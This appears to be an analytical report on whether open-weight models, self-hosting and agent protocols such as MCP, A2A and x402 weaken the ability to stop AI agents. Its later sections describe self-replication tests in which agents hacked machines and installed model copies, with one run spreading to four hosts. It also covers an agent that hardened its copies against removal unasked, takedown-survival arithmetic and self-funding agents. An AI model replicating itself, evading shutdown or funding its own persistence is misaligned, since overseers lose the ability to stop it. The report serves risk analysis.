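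| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 |
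| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | 40.7 |

The gap is small on question-answering tests and usually large on tasks where the model has to act, check the result and try again. This could be partly because both models are close to full marks on the easier question tests, which leaves little room for a gap. But the gap is also only 4.5 points on FrontierScience, where neither model is close to full marks.

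SWE-Bench Verified is the only agent task that doesn't show a large gap. It is public and well known, so developers have had plenty of opportunity to prepare for it, whereas CAISI keeps PortBench private. That can't fully explain the smaller gap, because the two hacking tests are also public and show large gaps.

The lag seems even larger on longer tasks. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model can stall either from lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

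The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has narrowed the gap on some agent tasks. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through typed commands, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5, according to a Chinese news report, 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But it came 13th on Agent Arena, the best result for an open-weight model. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real users' sessions, including complaints, corrections and failed commands. The result suggests that Kimi is less competitive in daily use than on Terminal-Bench, although a rank doesn't show the size of a gap, and several of the twelve models above it may be versions from a single company.

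These comparisons also overstate what a hostile operator loses by using an open-weight model. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but paying customers get them with safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. A criminal may well prefer a weaker model that never blocks requests to a stronger one that keeps blocking them.

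### From months to hours

METR's doubling time makes it possible to turn a lag into a difference in ability. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/3.6). With the best public models at 27 hours, this gives:

| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Factor | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 1.8 | About 15 hours |
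| 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated attacks | 2.6 | About 10 hours |
| 6 months | A middling assumption | 3.2 | About 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 4.7 | About 6 hours |

The Last Ones offers a rough check on these estimates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The American models therefore got 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3. If every step took the same time, the formula gives a lag of 2.7 months, compared with Raschka's figure of 95 days, or 3.1 months, for Kimi K3 at release. For GLM-5.2, the ratio is 2.6 and the implied lag is 4.9 months, within AISI's range of four to seven months.

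The agreement is encouraging, but the check favors the open-weight models. Later steps are probably harder than early ones, and no model can get past step 32, which lowers the leaders' average. METR's tasks are also mostly software work rather than network attacks. The formula applies one lag to tasks of every length, whereas AISI found a longer lag on longer tasks. For a job lasting many hours, 8.5 hours is probably a safer estimate than 15, even for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

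A model that is modestly behind in average progress can also be far behind in completed attacks. Kimi K3 got more than half as far as the best American models on average, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. It did worse still at writing exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score on ExploitBench as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20.

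An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying again. If each attempt on The Last Ones had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with one of the best models. This works if failing does the attacker little harm, but a failed attempt against a real company may set off an alarm, and The Last Ones doesn't simulate alarms.

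### Models that the companies keep to themselves

All the lags above are measured against publicly known models that have been tested, and most against models that anyone can buy. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of how far ahead a restricted model can be, because they included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. It was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, scoring 57.2% against 40.7% on ExploitBench, but barely ahead on PortBench (80.1% against 78.0%) and behind on the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive (65.6% against 70.5%).

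Companies disclose little about the models they use only internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence from Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. If a laboratory had a private model three months ahead of anything on sale, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be six months behind that model, which would have a time horizon of about 48 hours, compared with Kimi's 15.

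This private lead makes little direct difference to customers' agents, which can't use an unreleased model. But it gives the companies early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, and it means the most capable agents belong to the companies themselves. OpenAI's agents in July were an example.

### Does the gap preserve the off-switch?

One argument is that operators use hosted models because those models are the best, so they would lose capability by leaving, and this will remain true as long as closed models keep improving. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, makes a commercial version of this argument, that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and many people keep paying for them even though open models are improving. The arithmetic supports this argument, because with a steady six-month lag, open-weight models always manage tasks about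 a third as long as the best closed models do, but the difference in hours doubles whenever the time horizon does. The difference is 18.5 hours now and would be 37 hours 3.6 months later.

The opposing argument is that a harmful task needs only a certain level of ability. Open-weight models reach that level L months after hosted models do, and from then on no provider can take the ability away. AISI likewise notes that once weights are published, people can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody is watching. On this view, the off-switch protects against each new kind of harm for only a few months. With a six-month lag, open-weight models can already succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, and much ordinary fraud is easier than that.

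The threshold argument depends on whether a task gets harder as the best models improve. A fake invoice will have to fool the same accounts department next year, and sorting an inbox doesn't get much harder either. For tasks like these the argument seems right, and open-weight models have probably passed most of the thresholds already.

Other tasks are competitive. A software company competes with rivals who use the newest models. An attacker may face defenders who have used those models to find and fix the easy flaws, so a model five months behind would mostly find flaws that have already been fixed. For these tasks, the gap keeps cutting off access to hosted models effective, because an operator who loses the best model starts to fall behind its opponents.

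But many defenders are slow. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The model only had to be quicker than the update, which didn't require it to be the best in the world. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Last year's model is enough for an attacker whose target is a hospital that hasn't updated its software for a year.

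The answer therefore depends on the operator. A company whose agents write difficult software has a strong reason to stay with hosted models, so a provider can probably still stop those agents if they make a mistake. The owner of an agent that sorts email might switch to an open-weight model just to save money, without ever being banned, and the provider could then no longer stop the agent. A fraudster loses little by switching, while a spy agency attacking well-defended networks loses more, at least until open-weight models catch up with the hosted model it was using.

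This also means there is no single date when local models will be good enough to make the off-switch disappear. They become good enough for each fixed task a few months after hosted models can do it, but may not become good enough for contests while the gap lasts.

### What could widen the gap

Closed models may start improving faster. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If the doubling time fell to two months, open-weight models with a six-month lag could complete tasks only one-eighth as long as closed models could, or about 3.4 hours compared with 27. Open-weight developers can also use AI for research, but their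 models are weaker. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

Limited access to chips also constrains open-weight models, since Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. Chinese laboratories had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

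Slower releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose a developer is two months behind on each release day. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag averages eight months. Other developers would fill some of the gaps, though the rule affects Chinese developers too.

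Chinese developers may also publish fewer open-weight models. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the overseas deployment of restricted models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The proposal looks more like a way to delay or block particular releases than a plan to end open-weight releases. Companies can also withhold weights for their own reasons. Alibaba, whose open-weight Qwen models are widely used, launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

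If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models tomorrow, operators would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro, and open-weight models could still do everything they can do today. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind hosted models would grow by a month each month and reach six months around the start of March 2027. By then, an American model such as Ergo's successor might have overtaken it.

### Copying from hosted models

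If open-weight models owe much of their progress to distillation through fraudulent accounts, blocking it would widen the gap.

The evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the American models. This is plausible, because a hosted model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples to distil. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese opinion column, describes two quiet months for Chinese models after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, which some people took as proof that the Chinese developers depended on it. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. Either Moonshot could make progress without much distillation or the new defences didn't stop it, and neither possibility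 suggests that blocking distillation would widen the gap quickly.

### Removing dangerous knowledge first

A developer can try to leave the most dangerous skills out of a model it publishes. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. It was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had scored 33%.

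AISI's December tests support the same conclusion. Even after the removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest network. The removal may have slightly reduced the model's hacking ability, but that ability was still in the range that had worried governments in the spring. General skill at programming and planning probably carries over to hacking, and a developer can't remove that general skill without ruining the product. Somebody with the weights could also train some of the missing knowledge back in.

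People disagree about whether such skills should be public. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and says the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones yet. Testing needn't be the obstacle to including them, since CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, according to a former State Department official writing in Just Security. The official says the results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

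Licences give developers some control over a model after they publish it. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot could in principle use these agreements to require inference hosts to cut off dangerous customers, or it could refuse to deal with hosts that won't. The requirement doesn't apply to people who run the model only for their own use.

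## What does it take to run an agent with no model provider at all?

A person who runs an open-weight model for their own use needs a copy of the weights, electricity and a computer that can hold the model. The weights are usually free to download, so the computer is the main obstacle, and its memory largely determines which models it can run.

### Memory and speed

A model's weights take up this much memory:

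memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and people who run models at home usually compress them to about 4, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 GB and a model with one trillion needs 500 GB. Real files are close to their calculated sizes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, whose weights came to about 119 GB. The calculated size at 8 bits is 122 GB.

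The "A10B" in that name means the model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token. Models of this kind contain many small sub-networks, and a routing component picks a few of them for every token. The next token may need different ones, so the computer has to keep all 122 billion parameters in memory to avoid fetching some from disk, which is very slow.

A model runs faster when it uses fewer parameters per token, because the computer has to read each of those parameters from memory to write the token. Suppose a laptop can read 100 GB per second and each parameter takes 4 bits. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token has to read 13.5 GB per token, so it can write at most about 7 tokens per second. A model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token has to read 1.5 GB, which raises the limit to about 67. Real speeds are lower, but this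 difference is why people with ordinary computers like models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. In a fairly typical mid-sized design with 48 layers, each layer stores about 1,000 numbers per token at 16 bits, so the whole model stores roughly 0.1 MB per token. An OpenClaw conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes about 10 GB on top of the weights. This is consistent with Hugging Face's advice to have 32 GB for a 35-billion-parameter model, whose weights take 17.5 GB.

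Reading a long conversation also takes time. If the laptop processes 500 tokens a second, it needs more than three minutes to read 100,000. That delay is tolerable for an assistant that runs every half hour, and the software can save its work so that it reads only the new part next time. The delay would be impractical for an agent that had to reread the whole conversation with every request.

### From a laptop to a data centre

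The table matches three open-weight models to machines that could hold them. The rental prices for the two Qwen models come from Air and colleagues, who ran the models on data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 问舟, and its price is an estimate that applies the same hourly rate to 18 chips.

| Machine | Model | Weights at 4 bits | Renting data-centre chips instead |
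|---|---|---|---|
| Good laptop or gaming computer | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.5 GB | $1–2 an hour |
| Workstation | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 61 GB | $5–8 an hour |
| Data-centre server | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | About $45–72 an hour |

If an agent runs all month, the rent is between $730 and $1,460 for the smallest model and more than $30,000 for Kimi. A company could spread the cost of Kimi across hundreds of agents. A hobbyist with one agent would do much better to buy access from an inference host, but the agent would then depend again on a company that can refuse to serve it.

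Raschka put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best hosted model, but few people can run Kimi themselves. Someone with only a laptop and no provider is further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks of up to eight hours, but it compares leading models, most of which don't fit on a laptop, and Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

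Small models are good enough for many narrow jobs, though. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Sorting an inbox is harder, but a model on a good laptop can probably do it.

### How many machines already run their own models?

Nobody can count the laptops that run models privately, because their requests never leave the machine. The best count covers only machines that strangers can reach over the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running models locally. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and many have.

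SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these hosts, 36% appeared in only one observation and barely counted as servers. Another 13%, or about 23,000, accounted for 76% of all observations. About 5,000 hosts were both highly capable and online 87% of the time on average.

More than 48% of the hosts, or about 84,000, returned a label indicating that they could call tools. SentinelLABS treats this as the most serious risk it found, because an outsider might use such a host to run code or read private files. That probably overstates the risk for most of them, because the label describes what the model can do, and a host can return it with no harness connected to run the tools. The figure is better evidence of how many exposed machines could serve an agent than of how many were running one.

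Most of these machines couldn't have replaced a leading hosted model. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and 4-bit compression accounted for 72% of the formats the scan recorded. The most popular families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all well behind the open-weight models of late 2026. But a spammer doesn't need a leading model. An attacker can send work to an open host for free while the host's owner pays for the electricity, so a banned operator may not even need their own computer.

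The total could undercount or overcount local inference. It leaves out every machine whose owner kept the default setting, which is probably most of them, and every machine that runs a different program. It may also count some home computers several times, because home internet connections often change address.

### Spreading a model over volunteers' machines

People without a big server could in principle pool their computers, with each one holding a few layers of a large model. With its weights stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 59 home computers with 24 GB of graphics memory each. Every token would pass through all 59 in turn. If each step over the internet took 50 milliseconds, the group would produce one token about every three seconds, and a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 49 minutes.

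The group also needs spare machines for every part of the model, because if each computer is available 99% of the time, all 59 are available together only 55% of the time. The chain can process several conversations at once, which increases the group's total output, but each agent still waits just as long for its reply.

A mid-sized model is more practical. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would fit on three such computers and could produce about 7 tokens a second. But a single workstation can run it faster and doesn't depend on volunteers who might switch off their machines. Pooling mostly helps someone who wants a very large model, has little money and can wait, which describes few commercial agents and probably few criminals. If pooling did catch on, it would be hard to stop, because any volunteer could refuse to take part, but the model would stop only if every copy of some layer were lost.

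### Who can still stop the agent?

An agent without a model provider still depends on whoever supplies its computer, internet connection and money. These companies and people know different things about the agent.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The account, payments, chip use and volume of traffic | Shut down the server |
| Owner of the machine | Everything on it, if they look | Switch it off or delete the files |
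| Payment service | Who paid whom, and how much | Freeze the money, which stops the agent when a bill falls due |
| Internet provider | The customer's address and volume of traffic | Cut the connection, though the model keeps running |

A cloud company that hosts an agent is the closest substitute for a model provider that could cut it off. SentinelLABS notes that cloud companies can disable a server, revoke its credentials or block its traffic. If the harness runs on that server, shutting it down stops the agent more completely than a model provider's refusal would, because it also stops scheduled jobs and background programs. The operator can still start again elsewhere from a backup.

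The cloud company knows much less than a model provider about what the agent is doing, because it rents out a machine and normally doesn't look at what the customer does on it. It may notice a huge file transfer or a chip that is always busy, but Air and colleagues point out that legitimate AI companies produce the same signs all day. The cloud company may therefore be unable to tell a fraudster's agent from a start-up's chatbot.

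A cloud company is better placed to trace an agent once a victim complains. If the agent attacks from its own rented server, the victim's records contain an address that belongs to the cloud company, which can look up the customer directly. A model provider using Chocron and colleagues' scheme would have to search millions of conversations for a planted code. An operator can hide the link to the server by sending the traffic through somebody else's machine, and home connections are useful for this because websites tend to trust them.

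Cloud companies can also shut down only some self-hosted models. In the Ollama study, 32% of the hosts, or about 56,000, were with the largest cloud companies. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where no company can switch off the computer. SentinelLABS couldn't classify between 16% and 19%, depending on the method, so a security team that saw a problem with one of those machines might not know whom to call.

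If an agent running on its owner's laptop makes a mistake, the owner can easily stop it, for example by closing the lid. But the owner may be asleep or may not believe the complaint. An internet provider could stop the agent from sending more emails, but it would also cut off everyone else in the house. If the operator is hostile, often the only option left is a police raid, which may come weeks after the harm.

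### Could an agent keep itself running?

A person who chooses to host an agent pays its bills, repairs it and restarts it after a takedown, so the agent needs no special ability to keep itself running. An agent that nobody wants running has to find computers, move onto them and replace its copies faster than people delete them.

METR analysed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication", treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a category that no longer delays a release.

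Copying an agent that uses a hosted model is easy because the harness is small, but every copy still needs the provider. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) therefore defines self-replication more strictly, requiring an agent to deploy its weights, its code and the software that runs them on other machines without human supervision.

In 2025, models could do parts of this. AISI tested the separate skills in simplified, isolated settings and found that the leading models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI also found that they failed identity checks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants cloud companies to provide a second way to stop agents.

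Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and leave a working copy of an open-weight model there. In the second column of results, a refusal counts as a failure.

| Model running the agent | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
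| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The first column better shows what a hostile operator could do with an open-weight model, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The figure for Qwen3.6-27B comes from 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. Even so, a model small enough to run on a gaming computer did at least as well as one more than four times its size.

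Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves. If Anthropic cut off a Claude agent that had done this, the agent would stop but its Qwen copies would keep running. A provider that suspects an agent of doing this has to act before the agent finishes its first copy, which took 30 to 60 minutes in these tests.

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more computers, ending up on four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, with no human help. The researchers then stopped it.

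These results are far from showing that an agent could survive outside a test. The researchers told each agent which computer to attack. Every target had one easy flaw and no defences, and kept login details where the agent could find them, which real websites rarely do. Each target also had a powerful enough graphics chip, while most servers on the internet have none. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines that are also easy to break into is probably the main obstacle. Later copies also did worse. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of its second-stage runs and 6% of its third-stage runs.

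### Copies against takedowns

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a simple condition for survival by copying:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them. Air and colleagues compare their copying time of under an hour with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. On those numbers alone, the agent would make copies much faster than people could remove them.

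But the comparison leaves out the time it takes to find the next computer. Suppose each copy needs 20 days to find a suitable machine and survives for 10. It then produces half a successor on average, and the population dies out. If it finds a machine every 5 days, it produces two, and the population grows until suitable machines run out or defenders get faster. The 10-day figure may also be too high, since it covers intrusions of every kind, and an unauthorized model that keeps an expensive chip busy should be easier to notice than an intruder quietly stealing data.

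An agent could rent computers instead of breaking into them, but each copy of even a small model would then cost about $1,000 a month. The agent would have to earn that money, keep a payment account open and get past any identity check. Missing one bill would stop a copy, even if nobody had recognised it as dangerous. An agent with a willing human partner avoids most of these problems, because the partner can open the accounts. For the next few years, a persistent harmful agent seems more likely to have such a partner than to survive entirely alone.

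An agent that can survive without a provider would not necessarily try to. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025. But *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes two runs on a contained network in which an agent told to spread also made its copies harder to remove, without being asked.

### After the weights are public

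*The Closing Window* treats the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which governments could find and watch, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a pocket-sized disk.

Deleting a model's weights is no solution, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If the developer shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but could never be sure they had succeeded. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the authorities can no longer contain them. If the model can also copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to stop it, shutting it down could become extremely difficult. The paper accepts that some models with this ability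 might spread widely and still do little harm.

The paper proposes keeping cloud companies in control of the hardware. Governments would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage people to rent them instead, so that most chips stayed in a few large data centres that somebody could monitor. That would preserve a second way to stop agents that need serious hardware. It would do little about models that already run on gaming computers, and it would be a heavy burden on universities and small companies that want their own machines. The case for it depends on how dangerous small models become, which is hard to know in advance. The paper recommends acting early because a government may learn where the danger threshold was only after passing it.

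### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world. It considered only measures that might work globally and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and damage to power grids could cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

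Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but difficult, because the internet was built to survive the loss of its parts. The United States might be able to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But other computers keep copies of those records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical links would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete every copy without the internet to coordinate their work.

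The study's third option is to release other AI programs that hunt the rogue one or use up the computing power it needs. This might cause less collateral damage, but nobody has built such a tool, and it could itself get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on planning and prevention.

These options are far too drastic for any agent known today. If the authorities can locate the machines, they can cut the power to a data centre, which Vermeer also considers preferable to a pulse. Local measures like this work best against an agent nobody wants, because the owners of infected computers will usually help remove it once they know it is there. If thousands of people want to keep an agent running, each can hide a copy on a disconnected disk and restart it when the search is over.

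## Do open agent protocols make agents harder to stop?

Besides a model, an agent usually needs tools, and it may also need help from other agents and a way to pay for things. Agent protocols are public standards for connecting agents to these, so that an agent can use another company's service without custom code. Nobody owns these standards, but none of the main ones supplies a model. An agent that uses them therefore still stops if its model provider refuses to serve it and it has no other model. The protocols mainly affect how easily something else can take over a stopped agent's work.

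### One order, three protocols

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to find and order cheaper paper cups. The agent first checks the café's stock through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness sends the stock system a request containing the name of a tool and the item to look up, and the system returns the number of cups.

According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), each request in the protocol's current version, published on July 28, contains everything needed to answer it. If a tool has to remember something between requests, such as a shopping basket, it can give the model a reference number to send back later. That number is saved with the conversation, so if the agent's owner switches from Claude to GPT halfway through, GPT can continue filling the same basket.

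Next, the café's agent uses Agent2Agent (A2A) to look for another agent that specialises in finding suppliers. In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and how to reach it. The café's agent sends the supplier agent a message, gets back a task number and checks on the task until it finishes. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the café's agent never sees the other agent's tools, memory or model. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists all the fields on the card, and none is for the model.

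The supplier agent then needs price data that costs a few cents. It can buy this through x402, a payment standard that Base's *x402 payments* describes in four steps:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies with the web's "Payment Required" code, 402, and a price.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and delivers the data.

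The agent needs no subscription or API key. It usually pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the value of the dollar.

| Protocol | What it carries | Started by | Governed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Requests from an agent to a tool | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | Tasks from one agent to another | Google | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 17, 2026 |
| x402 | Payments | Coinbase | x402 Foundation, operating since July 14, 2026 |

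The Agentic AI Foundation and the x402 Foundation both belong to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations, many of them competitors, support A2A. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists 40 members of the x402 Foundation, including Google, Visa and Stripe. The two foundations publish specifications, but agents' requests don't pass through them, so they can't block those requests. They could change a specification in a future version, but developers could keep using the old one.

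### How the protocols weaken a cut-off

A2A makes models easier to replace, because the company behind the supplier agent could swap GPT for an open-weight model overnight without changing its Agent Card. But deliberate evasion is harder because the cards don't list the models agents use. If OpenAI has cut off one of the café's helpers, the café's agent can't tell from the cards which of the others also run on GPT. A victim of a harmful agent also can't tell from its card which provider to contact.

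A change to MCP also weakens cut-offs slightly. MCP's sampling feature lets a tool use the model of the agent that calls it, so if a provider refuses to serve the agent, the tool loses the model too. In the July version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project tells developers to stop adopting sampling and recommends that tools connect directly to a model provider instead. A tool with its own account keeps its model when the agent loses access, unless the provider also finds and closes the tool's account.

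### Five agents, three providers

Suppose the café has two agents of its own, a coordinator and a stock checker, which share an Anthropic account. The ordering, supplier and shipping agents come from three outside companies. The coordinator has already sent the ordering agent an order for cups, the supplier agent is still looking for lids, and the shipping agent is comparing couriers. None of the five agents has a backup model.

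| Agent | Model | If Anthropic closes the café's account | If Google cuts off the shipping company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Claude | Stops | Continues, and can look for another shipping agent |
| Stock checker | Claude | Stops | Continues |
| Supplier search | GPT | Finishes the search for lids | Continues |
| Ordering | GPT | Places the order for cups | Continues |
| Shipping | Gemini | Finishes comparing couriers | Stops |

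When Anthropic closes the café's account, the three outside agents keep running because their companies have their own accounts elsewhere. If one of them has a question for the coordinator, its task waits for an answer. The work therefore stops after the current tasks unless something replaces the coordinator.

A2A makes that replacement fairly easy. Its specification includes a command that lists all the tasks a client is allowed to see. A new coordinator running on Gemini could use the café's credentials to find the three unfinished tasks, collect the results and send out more work.

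Losing the shipping agent matters less than losing the coordinator, because the coordinator can read other Agent Cards and find a replacement. A provider that wants to stop a group of agents should therefore try to cut off the coordinator, although this won't cancel tasks it has already assigned.

This is a problem if the owner typed 10,000 cups instead of 1,000. Anthropic can stop the coordinator, but the ordering agent will still place the order. However, the coordinator's harness can send a cancellation without a model. If providers adopted a shared error code for safety stops, the harness could respond to it by cancelling all outstanding tasks.

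### Agents that buy their own inference

An agent with a wallet may be able to buy inference without a person's account. The most complete design is Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent that creates its own wallet and uses it to obtain an API key. It then pays Conway Cloud for servers and inference, with a choice of Claude, GPT, Gemini and the open-weight Kimi. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reports that Conway Cloud requires no account or identity check. The agent switches to a cheaper model when its balance gets low and stops when the balance reaches zero.

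The project's description of its design doesn't show that any automaton has earned enough to support itself. The nearest documented case is an agent that has its own wallet and automatically uses the money in it to top up its computing credits, according to the infrastructure company Autonomys. But users contribute the money, the credits pay for computing in general, and Autonomys is promoting the technology.

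Another public test, Circle's *Meet Steve* (2026), gave eight agents wallets and had them bet on the last three matches of the World Cup. The agents paid per request for data and other services, and none exceeded the spending limits Circle set. Circle provided the starting money and doesn't report that the agents paid for their own models.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* expresses the condition for an agent to fund itself as

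E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

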